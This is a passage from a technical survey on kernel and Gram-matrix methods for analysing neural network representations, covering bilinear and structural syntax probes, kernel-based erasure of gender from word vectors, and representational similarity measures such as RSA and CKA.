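(x·s + y·t)² = (x·s)² + 2(x·s)(y·t) + (y·t)².

A weighted sum of the middle terms over many training pairs has the form xᵀWy, where W is a matrix built from the training words. If W is the identity, this is x·y. A quadratic kernel can therefore represent the comparison, but the classifier has to learn W from examples. With 500-dimensional word vectors, W has 250,000 entries, while the datasets had between 1,692 and 14,547 pairs. This may be why the classifiers with quadratic kernels still had the problem.

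### Bilinear probes

A probe with the score xᵀWy is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed. The linear Gram matrix is the special case where W is the identity. Allowing other choices of W matters for relations that have a direction. A Gram matrix is symmetric, so its entry for "greed" and "love" can't show which word is the subject and which the object. A bilinear probe can score the two orders differently because W need not be symmetric, and exchanging the words has the same effect as transposing W.

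Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained small language models from scratch on facts such as who is whose husband or daughter in 1,000 invented families. They tried to read these relations from the activations for pairs of names. In a model that could infer reversed facts it had never seen, a bilinear probe reached over 95% accuracy in the middle layers, on families outside the probe's training set. Two alternatives, one that predicted the second activation by adding a fixed vector to the first and one that applied a linear map to the first, scored near or below one third. A method would score one third if it recognised the family but ignored which member the question was about.

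The bilinear probe had about 800,000 weights per relation, many more than the fixed vector, so the comparison is uneven. But the bilinear probe did poorly on a second model, which had memorised the training facts and couldn't infer the reversed ones. The probe's flexibility alone therefore doesn't explain its high accuracy on the first model.

Relations between ordinary words are much harder for probes to detect. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, trained bilinear probes to tell apart six relations between nouns, including synonyms, opposites, and parts and wholes. They tested the probes on words that didn't appear in training, and subtracted the score of an identical probe trained on random vectors. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.25 for pairs like "robin" and "bird" and 0.10 for synonyms. None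 of the three language models tested reached 0.30 on any of the six relations.

Cao and colleagues take the low scores as evidence about the models' representations, but overfitting could also explain them. For Llama, each relation's W has 16.8 million entries, while the data contain only about 9,600 distinct pairs of related word senses. Each pair supplies about 230 examples on average, because the same words occur in several sentences, but these examples are far from independent.

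### The structural probe

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically. In "greed can blind love", "greed", "can" and "love" all depend on "blind". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "greed" is one link from "blind" and two from "love".

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether distances between activations match these tree distances. Their probe learns a matrix B, which projects each activation h to a shorter vector Bh, and predicts the tree distance between words i and j as

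‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

Training minimises the average absolute difference between the predicted and true distances over all pairs of words in a sentence. The researchers recover a tree for a new sentence by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total predicted distance.

Squared distances can match a tree exactly. Suppose B places "blind" at (0, 0, 0) and the other three words at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each of the three is then at squared distance 1 from "blind" and 2 from the other two, just as in the tree. The same construction works for any tree if every link gets its own perpendicular direction. Ordinary distances can't match even this small tree, because "blind" would have to lie halfway between each pair of the other words.

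The structural probe is often called linear, but only the projection is linear. With A = BᵀB, the predicted distance is

hᵢᵀAhᵢ + hⱼᵀAhⱼ − 2hᵢᵀAhⱼ,

which is quadratic in the activations, so doubling every activation quadruples it. The last term is a bilinear probe. The formula is also the one that gives squared distances from a Gram matrix, Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, applied to the projected activations. The structural probe is therefore a Gram-matrix probe with a linear kernel and a learned projection.

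On English newspaper text, the probe recovered 82.5% of the links from layer 15 of BERT-large. Linking each word to its neighbour recovers 48.9%, and applying the probe to a network with an untrained layer for combining words recovers 59.8%. Accuracy stopped improving once Bh had 64 to 128 coordinates, compared with 1,024 in each BERT-large activation. Distances don't show which end of a link is the head, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict each word's depth in the tree from ‖Bh‖². This probe predicts a label for a single word, but it is also quadratic in the activation.

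### Adding a kernel

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, saw no reason why a network should store syntax in a form that suits a linear projection. They replaced the inner products of projected activations with a kernel κ, which gives the squared distance

κ(hᵢ, hᵢ) − 2κ(hᵢ, hⱼ) + κ(hⱼ, hⱼ).

For the RBF kernel, this becomes

2 − 2 exp(−‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

The entries of B are still the only trained parameters, so the probe has the same number as before. The researchers didn't use a neural network probe because it would have had far more parameters, making the comparison unequal.

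They tested the probes on the last layer of multilingual BERT, with up to 12,000 sentences in each of six languages. They measured the percentage of correct links and the rank correlation between predicted and true distances for all pairs of words:

| Language | Links, linear | Links, RBF | Correlation, linear | Correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.39% | 60.99% | 0.674 | 0.694 |
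| English | 57.96% | 62.77% | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.90% | 63.08% | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.63% | 71.87% | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.52% | 56.96% | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.87% | 61.67% | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF probe recovered more links than the linear probe in all six languages, and each improvement was statistically significant. It had a higher distance correlation than the linear probe in three languages, and the highest of any kernel in two of them. In the third, Tamil, a polynomial kernel did better. The polynomial kernel recovered more links than the linear probe in English and Tamil and fewer in the other four languages. A sigmoid kernel, which applies tanh to the inner product, did worse than the linear probe everywhere.

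White and colleagues conclude that BERT may encode at least some of its syntactic information nonlinearly. They attribute the improvement to the specific form of the RBF kernel, because the other kernels gave no consistent gain.

### The same matrix gives the same tree

The RBF distance can't recover any tree that the linear probe couldn't. For a fixed B, it always rises with the linear distance, so both distances rank word pairs in the same order. With σ² = 1/2, for example, squared linear distances of 1, 4 and 9 become 1.26, 1.96 and 1.9998. A minimum spanning tree depends only on this order, because it can be built by going through the possible links from shortest to longest and adding each one unless it would close a loop. The rank correlation also depends only on the order.

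Hewitt and Manning also note that taking the square root of their distances changes neither the tree nor their scores. By the same reasoning, a linear structural probe with the RBF probe's B would recover the same 62.77% of English links. The improvement must come from training, which produces a different B when it fits tree distances through the RBF formula.

The formula probably helps because it makes distant pairs matter less. The squared RBF distance can't exceed 2, so it can't match a tree distance of 5 or 10. Once two words are far apart, moving them further hardly changes the prediction, so training concentrates on pairs of nearby words, which largely decide which links the tree contains. White and colleagues say this partly explains why the RBF kernel did better on links than on correlation.

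An earlier experiment produced the same pattern without a nonlinear kernel. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) kept the linear structural probe's distance formula and changed only the training loss. The new loss was the total length of the correct tree minus that of the minimum spanning tree, which is zero when the two trees match, instead of the error in every distance. This probe only has to place linked words near each other and other words far apart. It recovered more links in seven of nine languages, and in English the gain was 11.1 percentage points, more than twice the RBF kernel's 4.8. Its distance correlation was lower in all nine languages, but when the researchers recalculated the distances from the recovered trees, the average difference in correlation was only 0.0006.

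White and colleagues used the same experimental design, version of multilingual BERT and collection of parsed sentences, so the two gains are roughly comparable. The RBF result is therefore weak evidence that BERT encodes syntax nonlinearly. It is weaker still because White and colleagues credit the gain to the RBF kernel together with a penalty on B, and their results don't separate the two. Their formula for the linear probe also lacks the square that Hewitt and Manning found to work better. If the experiments left it out too, the baseline was weaker than it needed to be.

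Polynomial and sigmoid kernels, by contrast, can change the order of the distances. With the squared inner product, for instance, the projected vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a distance of 0, although they are far apart under the linear kernel. These kernels could therefore have recovered new trees from the same B, but they gave no consistent gain.

Probes with equal parameter counts don't necessarily have equal capacity. The linear, polynomial and RBF probes all have one parameter per entry of B, but the polynomial probe can produce different trees from the other two. The linear and RBF probes do have equal capacity for recovering trees, but that is because their distances always have the same order. In general, parameter count can be a very poor guide to capacity. A rule that predicts "yes" when sin(wx) is positive has a single parameter w, yet it can fit any labels on arbitrarily large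 sets of suitably chosen points. White and colleagues acknowledge that their argument about complexity depends on treating the parameter count as a good proxy.

### Attention and the RBF kernel

White and colleagues suggest that the RBF kernel works well because it resembles *attention*, the operation by which each word in BERT gathers information from other words. An attention head turns the activation of the word that is gathering information into a query q, and each word's activation into a key k. It gives each word a weight proportional to exp(q·k/√m), where m is the length of these vectors. If q and k both have length 1, then ‖q − k‖² = 2 − 2q·k, and so

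exp(−‖q − k‖² / 2√m) = exp(−1/√m) · exp(q·k/√m).

The first factor on the right is the same for every word, so the attention weights are proportional to an RBF kernel with σ² = √m.

The unit-length assumption is hard to defend. BERT's attention heads use m = 64, so with unit-length queries and keys, q·k/√m would lie between −1/8 and 1/8, and the largest weight could exceed the smallest by only 28%. Every word would attend almost equally to every other. But Clark and colleagues found some much more selective heads, in which a word attends mainly to the word it depends on (cited in Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*).

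Without the assumption, the attention weight is the RBF kernel multiplied by exp(‖q‖²/2√m) and exp(‖k‖²/2√m). The query factor cancels when the head scales its weights to add up to 1, but the key factor remains. A word with a long key can therefore attract attention from words that aren't close to it. An RBF kernel is also symmetric, but attention uses different matrices for queries and keys, so the weight from "greed" to "blind" can differ from the weight from "blind" to "greed".

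The argument has another gap because the experiments used BERT's last layer, whose output doesn't feed into another attention layer. White and colleagues reply that each layer passes on most of its input unchanged, so the last layer should resemble earlier ones.

The resemblance to attention is at least as good a reason to use pairwise products as to use the RBF kernel. Before the exponential, the attention score is a bilinear function of the two activations, as Kim and colleagues also point out. The exponential doesn't change which word scores highest.

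### Later structural probes

Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, couldn't reproduce the kernel experiments because, they said, the description of how to compute the distances was unclear. They instead applied a nonlinear function to each projected activation separately and measured the distance between the results. On the last layer, their "RBF" version recovered 69.71% of links in BERT and 60.77% in BERT-large, compared with 66.65% and 60.10% for the linear probe.

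The printed function, exp(−‖Bh‖²/2σ²), turns each word into a single number that depends only on the length of Bh. It is not an RBF kernel, so its results neither confirm nor refute the earlier result. The minimum spanning tree of distinct points on a line is a chain, in which no word has more than two links. This probe therefore cannot recover the tree for "greed can blind love", in which one word has three. The code may have applied the function to each coordinate instead, as the paper's polynomial and sigmoid versions do.

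Recent studies have mostly kept the linear form. For example, the 2026 paper *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* uses squared distances after a projection to 64 coordinates, much as in 2019.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The probes found syntactic links far more accurately than distances between raw activations did. Those distances can be computed from the Gram matrix HHᵀ alone, which means much of the probes' accuracy depends on learning B. The probes were also biased towards linking nearby words. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", they tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". They did about as badly as the raw activations on the most deeply nested structures.

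Diego-Simón and colleagues mention nonlinear encoding as one possible cause. They also suggest that the training data contain too many links between neighbouring words, and that the language models may not fully represent the structure. An RBF kernel would be a poor test of nonlinear encoding because it can't change the tree for a given B. A better test would compare a kernel that can reorder the distances with a linear probe trained directly to recover trees, like the one Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained.

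Vigneaux and colleagues measured probe accuracy separately for each grammatical relation in five models, the largest of them GPT-J-6B. Links between a passive verb and its auxiliary were among the easiest to recover, and links between clauses were among the hardest, even when they were just as common. The usual distance between the linked words and the variety of the head words predicted most of the variation in accuracy. They measured variety with an entropy that treats similar words as partly the same, so pairwise similarities help explain the probe's errors here and are not an input to the probe.

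A probe that recovers syntax trees more accurately may still reveal little about a model's grammatical ability. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 language models and found that the syntactic features extracted by probing did not predict the models' performance on targeted grammar tests.

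## Erasing gender from word vectors with kernels

Another way to test how vectors encode a property is to remove it and see whether a classifier can still recover it. If the property is encoded in the feature space of one particular kernel, removing it there should prevent any other classifier from recovering it. Ravfogel and colleagues tried this in 2022 with the gender of English words. Their method often prevented a classifier that used the same kernel from recovering gender, but a small neural network still recovered it almost perfectly.

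Concept erasure is the task of changing vectors so that they no longer reveal a concept, such as gender, but keep as much other information as possible. One use is to prevent a system that screens job applications from using the applicant's gender.

### A projection against a classifier

The linear version of the method sets a projection against a classifier. The projection removes one direction w from every vector x:

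Px = x − w(w·x)/(w·w).

The classifier is a linear probe that predicts the label from Px. Training alternates between improving the probe and changing the projection to make the probe's loss as large as possible. If this succeeds, no linear probe can predict the label from Px better than guessing.

Both sides use the vectors only through inner products, so a kernel can take their place. The direction w becomes a weighted sum of transformed training points, Σ αₙΦ(xₙ), and the similarity of two points after erasure is

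k′(x, z) = k(x, z) − a(x)a(z)/(αᵀKα), where a(x) = Σ αₙk(xₙ, x).

The four points whose label is the product of their coordinates make a good check. With the squared kernel and the labels as weights, a(x) is 8 times the label and αᵀKα is 32. Erasure therefore lowers the similarity of two points with the same label from 4 to 2 and raises the similarity of two points with different labels from 0 to 2. Every entry of the Gram matrix becomes 2, so a probe with this kernel can no longer tell the points apart.

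Evaluating the exact kernel version takes on the order of N⁴ steps for N words, so Ravfogel and colleagues used the Nyström approximation instead.

This produces transformed vectors PΦ(x), but other classifiers need ordinary word vectors. The final step trains a neural network f to map each original vector to a new one by minimising

‖PΦ(x) − Φ(f(x))‖² + ‖(I − P)Φ(f(x))‖².

The first term makes the features of the new vector match the erased features. The second penalises any trace of the removed direction.

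### The single-kernel hypothesis

Ravfogel and colleagues tested what they call the *exhaustive RKHS hypothesis*, where RKHS (reproducing kernel Hilbert space) is the technical name for a kernel's feature space. The hypothesis is that some kernel captures gender so fully that once gender is erased in that kernel's feature space, no nonlinear classifier can recover it from the new word vectors.

The experiment used 300-coordinate GloVe word vectors, scaled to length 1. The gender labels came from projecting each vector onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" and taking the 7,500 words at each end. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel predicted these labels with over 99% accuracy. This is unsurprising for the linear kernel, because the labels came from a linear projection.

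After erasure, accuracy depended heavily on whether the classifier used the same kernel with the same settings:

| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel | Polynomial, other settings | Linear | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 54% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 55% | 97% |
| RBF | 69% | 98% | 59% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 61% | 97% |

The Laplace kernel resembles the RBF kernel but sums the absolute differences between coordinates rather than their squares. The neural network had a single hidden layer of 128 units. Combining several kernels gave no better protection than using one. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis was false and that exhaustive erasure remained an open problem.

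Another test for stereotyped associations measured whether male first names lie closer than female ones to the names of scientific fields, relative to artistic ones. After erasure, the test statistic fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 for every kernel, so nonlinear kernels had no advantage over the linear one.

The erasure did little damage to other information. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements of word similarity fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. In a separate experiment using BERT vectors of short biographies and only the RBF kernel, accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 76.93% to 74.19%.

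### What same-kernel success shows

A low number in the "same kernel" column does not show that the vectors store gender in that kernel's features. Erasing gender with the linear, polynomial or RBF kernel substantially reduced the accuracy of a classifier using the same kernel, and the three can't all be the single format in which the vectors store gender. Gender can be readable from a kernel's features simply because those features are computed from vectors that contain it. GloVe also has no later layers that could use one set of features rather than another. Even in a deep network, removing what a probe finds would not by itself show that the network relied on it.

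Some of the scores may also be low because the classifiers were weak. A classifier with a sigmoid kernel, tanh(γx·z), scored 49% after every kind of erasure, with no variation between runs, as it would if it gave every word the same label. For vectors of length 1 and γ = 0.01, this kernel is almost exactly the linear kernel divided by 100. If all the classifiers had the same penalty on large weights, it would have constrained this one far more than the linear classifier, which scored between 54% and 65%.

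Accuracy also varied widely around these averages. With the RBF kernel exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), same-kernel accuracy was 49% for γ = 0.1, 68% for 0.15 and 89% for 0.2. One polynomial kernel of degree 3 reached 93%. Erasure had worked in the approximate feature space, where a linear classifier scored 50.59%, compared with 50.58% for always guessing the more common label. The gender information must therefore have returned when the researchers mapped the vectors back or replaced the approximate kernel with the exact one.

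### Other explanations of the failed transfer

Several of the kernels were close to linear. For vectors of length 1, the RBF kernel with γ = 0.1 expands to

0.82 + 0.16(x·z) + 0.016(x·z)² + …

so the squared term is at most a tenth of the linear one. Erasing gender with this kernel may do little more than linear erasure, and the rows of the table for linear and RBF erasure are indeed very similar once the classifier uses a different kernel. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Laplace kernel is far from linear and transferred no better.

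The approximate feature map is another possible cause. A degree-2 polynomial kernel on 300 coordinates has 45,451 features, including the constant, and the Nyström method replaced them with 1,024. Any information about gender in the discarded directions would have escaped erasure, and the classifiers that tried to recover gender could have used it because their kernels were exact.

Mapping back is probably the more serious problem, because there may be no point with the erased features. In the four-point example, erasure changes every point's features to (1, 0, 1). A real point with these features would need x₁² = 1, x₂² = 1 and x₁x₂ = 0, which is impossible. The smallest loss the network f can reach is 1 per point. It reaches this loss if it maps every point to (1, 0), which hides the label, but also if it maps P and S to (1, 0) and Q and R to (0, 1). In the second case, a linear probe can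 read the label, which it couldn't do before the erasure.

The exact RBF kernel always has this problem. Since k(x, x) = 1, every transformed point has length 1. The projection shortens every point that it changes, so no word vector maps to the shortened point.

Ravfogel and colleagues report an average relative error of 1.8% for the mapping, with a range from 0.45% to 7.94%. In the expansion above, the terms beyond the linear one also make up only about 1.8% of a transformed vector's squared length, so an average error could be as large as everything the RBF kernel adds to a linear one. The experiment shows convincingly that this procedure doesn't erase gender, but it is much weaker evidence that no single kernel could.

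### Linear erasure without a contest

A year later, *LEACE* (2023) replaced the linear contest with a formula. The paper proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant prediction, under every convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same mean vector. The "if" direction follows from convexity, because a probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If the means coincide, the probe can therefore do no better than the constant prediction it makes at that shared mean.

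The method rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions correlated with the label, and undoes the rescaling. This equalizes the class means with the smallest possible average squared change to the vectors. For a yes-or-no concept, it removes one dimension.

Equal means are a weak condition. In the four-point example, both classes have a mean of zero, so LEACE would leave the points unchanged even though they determine the label completely. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that neural networks may still recover a concept after linear erasure, and that even a linear score can stay informative when measured by how well it ranks pairs. The same is true of accuracy, since a linear probe can classify three of the four points correctly.

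### Matching whole distributions

Recent methods use kernels to measure how much of the concept is left in the new vectors, instead of deleting a direction from transformed vectors. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), the distance between the two class means in a kernel's feature space. Its square is the average similarity within the first class, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. For the four points, the squared MMD is 0 with the linear kernel, 8 with the squared kernel and 0.40 with the RBF kernel exp(−d²/4).

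For an RBF kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two classes have identical distributions, in which case no classifier can separate them. Kernels with this property are called *characteristic*.

Their method, LEOPARD, looks for a projection of the original vectors that makes the MMD small. The projection is linear, but it can remove many dimensions. In the four-point example, dropping x₂ is enough, because each value of x₁ then occurs once with each label. The version with the best results applies LEACE first.

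Saillenfest and Lemberger tested several methods on GloVe, with a somewhat different selection of words from the 2022 experiment. FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that train a neural network to do the erasing. The table gives a new neural network's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words, where chance is 50%, and the vectors' correlation with human judgements of word similarity:

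| Method | Gender accuracy | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.70 |
| LEACE | 96.3% | 0.69 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.58 |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 0.57 |
| LEOPARD, keeping 125 dimensions | 51.8% | 0.64 |

LEACE leaves the neural network almost as accurate as the 2022 method did. The other three methods reduce its accuracy to close to chance but lose more of the words' meaning.

These results also narrow down the possible causes of the 2022 failure with the RBF kernel. If the class means are equal in the kernel's feature space, and the erased features correspond to actual vectors, then the two classes of vectors have the same distribution. Exact erasure with an exact mapping back would therefore have prevented every classifier from recovering gender. The failure must come from the approximations, the limited sample, or the lack of an exact mapping back.

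Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain the failure differently in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. They argue that linear erasure in a kernel's space stops only linear classifiers in that space, and that a nonlinear classifier can still use what remains. The two explanations are compatible. A nonlinear classifier can detect gender in PΦ(x) even when a linear one can't, because PΦ(x) isn't the transformed version of any real vector.

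Their method, Obliviator, trains an encoder to minimise the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC). To compute HSIC, we build one Gram matrix for the vectors and another for the labels, centre both, multiply matching entries and average the products. With characteristic kernels, the population HSIC is zero only if the vectors and labels are independent. For a yes-or-no label in fixed proportions, HSIC is proportional to the squared MMD.

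In these methods the Gram matrix summarises a whole dataset rather than a single point, and a nonlinear kernel makes the summary sensitive to differences that a linear probe misses. But as with kernel probes, comparing pairs is mainly a convenience, since random Fourier features could approximate the MMD by processing one vector at a time.

### The cost of erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much information can survive erasing a concept. When each vector determines the concept, the maximum is the entropy of the vectors minus the entropy of the concept. The four points have 2 bits of entropy and the label has 1, so at most 1 bit can remain, and dropping x₂ keeps that bit. The limit can be reached only if the classes have the same probabilities up to a reordering of their vectors.

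On the BERT biographies, hiding gender more effectively has reduced profession accuracy more than the 2022 experiment suggested. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that after LEACE, a neural network could still predict gender with 98.6% accuracy, and profession accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 79.8%. LEOPARD with 150 dimensions reduced gender accuracy to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing, but profession accuracy fell to 65.5%. The 2022 method may therefore have caused only small losses because it removed very little gender information.

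Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) have since reduced the loss in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train an encoder to minimise HSIC and a decoder to reconstruct the original vector from the erased one and the gender label. At about 56% gender accuracy, their method kept profession accuracy at about 74%, compared with 61% for Obliviator, even though Obliviator had access to the profession labels. They prove that if the erased vector were fully independent of gender and the decoder's reconstruction were perfect, the method would remove gender and preserve everything else. The proof assumes that gender is independent of the other information in the vectors, which is doubtful for biographies, and training on a finite sample guarantees neither full independence nor perfect reconstruction.

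Near-chance accuracy also depends on the classifier used to recover the concept. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that KRaM reduced accuracy to within 3 points of chance on the biographies. Akbari and colleagues ran a comparable experiment but took the highest score among several nonlinear classifiers. The best earlier method they tested still left accuracy 8 points above chance.

The 2022 conclusion therefore holds only in part. Erasing a direction in one kernel's space still gives no general protection, and no method guarantees complete nonlinear erasure from a finite sample. But in practice, researchers can now reduce the accuracy of the classifiers they test to near chance. Saillenfest and Lemberger used a mixture of five RBF kernels and report comparable results with just one. Success with one kernel doesn't show that the vectors encode gender in its features, because a characteristic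 kernel can detect any difference between two distributions, however the vectors encode it.

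## Comparing whole similarity matrices

HSIC measures how well the similarities between vectors match the similarities between their labels. Researchers use the same idea to compare two neural networks, or a network and a brain. They present the same inputs to both, compute a table of pairwise similarities for each, and measure how well the two tables agree. The score can be almost 1 even when a linear probe can read a property perfectly from one network and not at all from the other, so a high score doesn't show that both systems hold the same information.

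### Representational similarity analysis and CKA

Neuroscientists have used *representational similarity analysis* (RSA) since 2008. A researcher computes a matrix of similarities or distances between every pair of inputs for each system, then correlates the entries above the diagonal in the two matrices. According to *The topology of representational geometry*, neuroimaging studies commonly use Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the entries. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes RSA's popularity for comparing networks with brains partly to its having no parameters to fit. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) shows that RSA with Euclidean distances depends only on the two Gram matrices, because the squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

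*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) rescales HSIC to lie between 0 and 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. For Gram matrices K and L,

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

With linear kernels and centred activations H₁ and H₂, this becomes

CKA = ‖H₁ᵀH₂‖² / (‖H₁ᵀH₁‖ · ‖H₂ᵀH₂‖),

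where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared inner products between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other.

Suppose network A has two neurons that store x₁ and x₂, and network B has two that store x₁ and the label y, which is the product of the coordinates. Over the four points P, Q, R and S, each neuron's activations form a vector with a squared length of 4, perpendicular to the vector of any neuron that stores something else. The numerator is therefore 4² = 16, the denominator is √32 · √32 = 32, and CKA is 0.5.

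RSA gives −0.5 for the same two networks because it compares only the entries above the diagonal, where the matrices differ. The least similar pairs are P–S and Q–R in network A but P–R and Q–S in network B. CKA also counts the diagonal, where the two matrices are identical. Using only four inputs exaggerates the difference between the RSA and CKA scores, because the diagonal makes up a quarter of each matrix.

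CKA also depends on the choice of kernel. With the RBF kernel exp(−d²/4), it rises from 0.5 to 0.87, because the RBF features of network A include y as a weak component and those of network B include x₂. With a much wider kernel, exp(−d²/40), which is almost linear, CKA falls to 0.55. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, warn that CKA with a poorly chosen RBF width may therefore capture only linear relationships. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from RBF and linear kernels in most experiments and mainly used the linear kernel.

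The best measure depends on the purpose. Islam and colleagues ran a standard set of tests, such as whether a measure can distinguish networks trained on correct labels from networks trained on partly random labels. Their own measure, which compares only near neighbours, did best on image networks, while CKA clearly did best on language models.

### Rotations and single neurons

A Gram matrix stays the same under any rotation or reflection R of the activations, because RRᵀ is the identity:

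(HR)(HR)ᵀ = HRRᵀHᵀ = HHᵀ.

This makes it possible to compare networks. A given neuron in one network has no natural counterpart in another, and the two networks may have different numbers of neurons, but their Gram matrices both have one row per input. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could match corresponding layers in networks that started from different random weights, where earlier measures failed. Rotations were an obstacle with adapter weights, and a Gram matrix might happen to cancel them. Here, cancelling rotations is the reason for using a Gram matrix.

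However, K does not show which neuron or direction carried a property. Rotating network A by 45 degrees (with a reflection) moves P, Q, R and S to (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (0, −1.41) and (−1.41, 0). Each neuron stored one property before the rotation, but afterwards the first neuron is nonzero only for P and S, and the second only for Q and R. The rotation changes neither K nor the best accuracy of a linear probe, but the probe's weight vector still identifies a direction in the particular network, which a researcher can then test.

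Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, base a critique of RSA and CKA on this loss. They trained small image networks to recognise handwritten digits, with a second training objective that pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. Twenty networks trained this way had an average CKA of 0.976 relative to the baseline, the same as twenty ordinary networks. The RSA scores, 0.961 and 0.958, did not differ significantly.

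The neurons had changed a great deal. Bertram and colleagues described each neuron by its responses to the inputs, then measured how well the distances within one cloud of neurons matched those within the other. This similarity was 0.958 for ordinary networks and 0.502 for the specialised ones. The specialised networks also relied on more separate sets of neurons for different digits, and they averaged 28.2% accuracy on heavily blurred images, compared with 31.8% for the ordinary networks.

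They found the same insensitivity in recordings from mice. In the retina and visual cortex, RSA and CKA scores stayed near their maximum when the researchers kept only 5% of the neurons, even when they chose those neurons at random. Samples of about 100 neurons drawn from a few functional groups scored nearly as well as samples spread over the whole population. A nearest-neighbour classifier was more sensitive, and in one cortical dataset its accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.20.

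The critique is convincing about what a high score can't establish, and Bertram and colleagues claim no more than that. They acknowledge that RSA and CKA were never meant to show that two systems use the same circuits. Their training objective changed both how sharply neurons responded and how they were connected, so the experiment doesn't isolate which change affected the results on blurred images. RSA and CKA were also somewhat sensitive to these changes. With the specialisation objective five times as strong, CKA fell to 0.936 and RSA to 0.897.

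Similarity matrices can also differ between networks that compute the same function. Kornblith and colleagues point out that multiplying activations by any invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by its inverse, leaves the network's output unchanged. For instance, making one neuron's activation ten times larger and its outgoing weights ten times smaller would change K but not the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) examines this freedom in deep linear networks and concludes that RSA reliably reflects shared function only when extra constraints force a unique similarity matrix. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that symmetries in the inputs have a similar effect in nonlinear networks. Training noise can then make the similarity matrix drift between equally good solutions.

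### Sentences and parse trees

A network's similarity matrix can also be compared with one computed from something other than a network. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, compared similarities between sentence activations with similarities between the sentences' parse trees. Each data point here is a whole sentence with its own tree, whereas the structural probe is used to find a tree inside one sentence.

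A tree has no fixed list of coordinates, so Chrupała and Alishahi used a *tree kernel*, which counts the fragments that two trees share. The tree for "the apple" has six fragments: the article with its word, the noun with its word, and four versions of the whole phrase with each word either filled in or left out. It shares three with the tree for "the dog", which also has six. Dividing the shared count by √(6 · 6) gives a similarity of 0.5. A parameter λ below 1 reduces the weight of large fragments. To keep shared vocabulary from raising the score in the English experiments, they replaced every word in the trees with the same symbol, which would make the trees for "the apple" and "the dog" identical.

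They first tested the method on arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)−(3+7)), evaluated modulo 10. They trained one network to calculate the value, another to predict the depth of the tree, and a third to rewrite the expression with each operator in front. Rewriting depends most on the structure, and with λ = 0.5 the network trained to do it had the highest RSA score, 0.53. The value network scored 0.01 and the depth network −0.06. An untrained network scored −0.33, so a score near zero could reflect some learning.

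They also introduced a second method, RSA-regress, which resembles the probes on Gram matrices discussed earlier. It computes each sentence's similarities to 200 reference sentences, once using activations and once using trees, and fits a penalised linear regression to predict the tree similarities from the activation similarities. The score is the correlation between predicted and true tree similarities on held-out sentences.

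For English, they used 2,002 sentences from blogs, emails, reviews and similar sources. They tested BERT-large and InferSent, an earlier sentence encoder, along with untrained copies of both and simple word counts:

| Encoder | RSA, λ = 0.5 | RSA, λ = 1 | RSA-regress, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| InferSent, untrained | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| InferSent, trained | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
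| BERT, best layer, untrained | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.53 |
| BERT, best layer, trained | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.70 |

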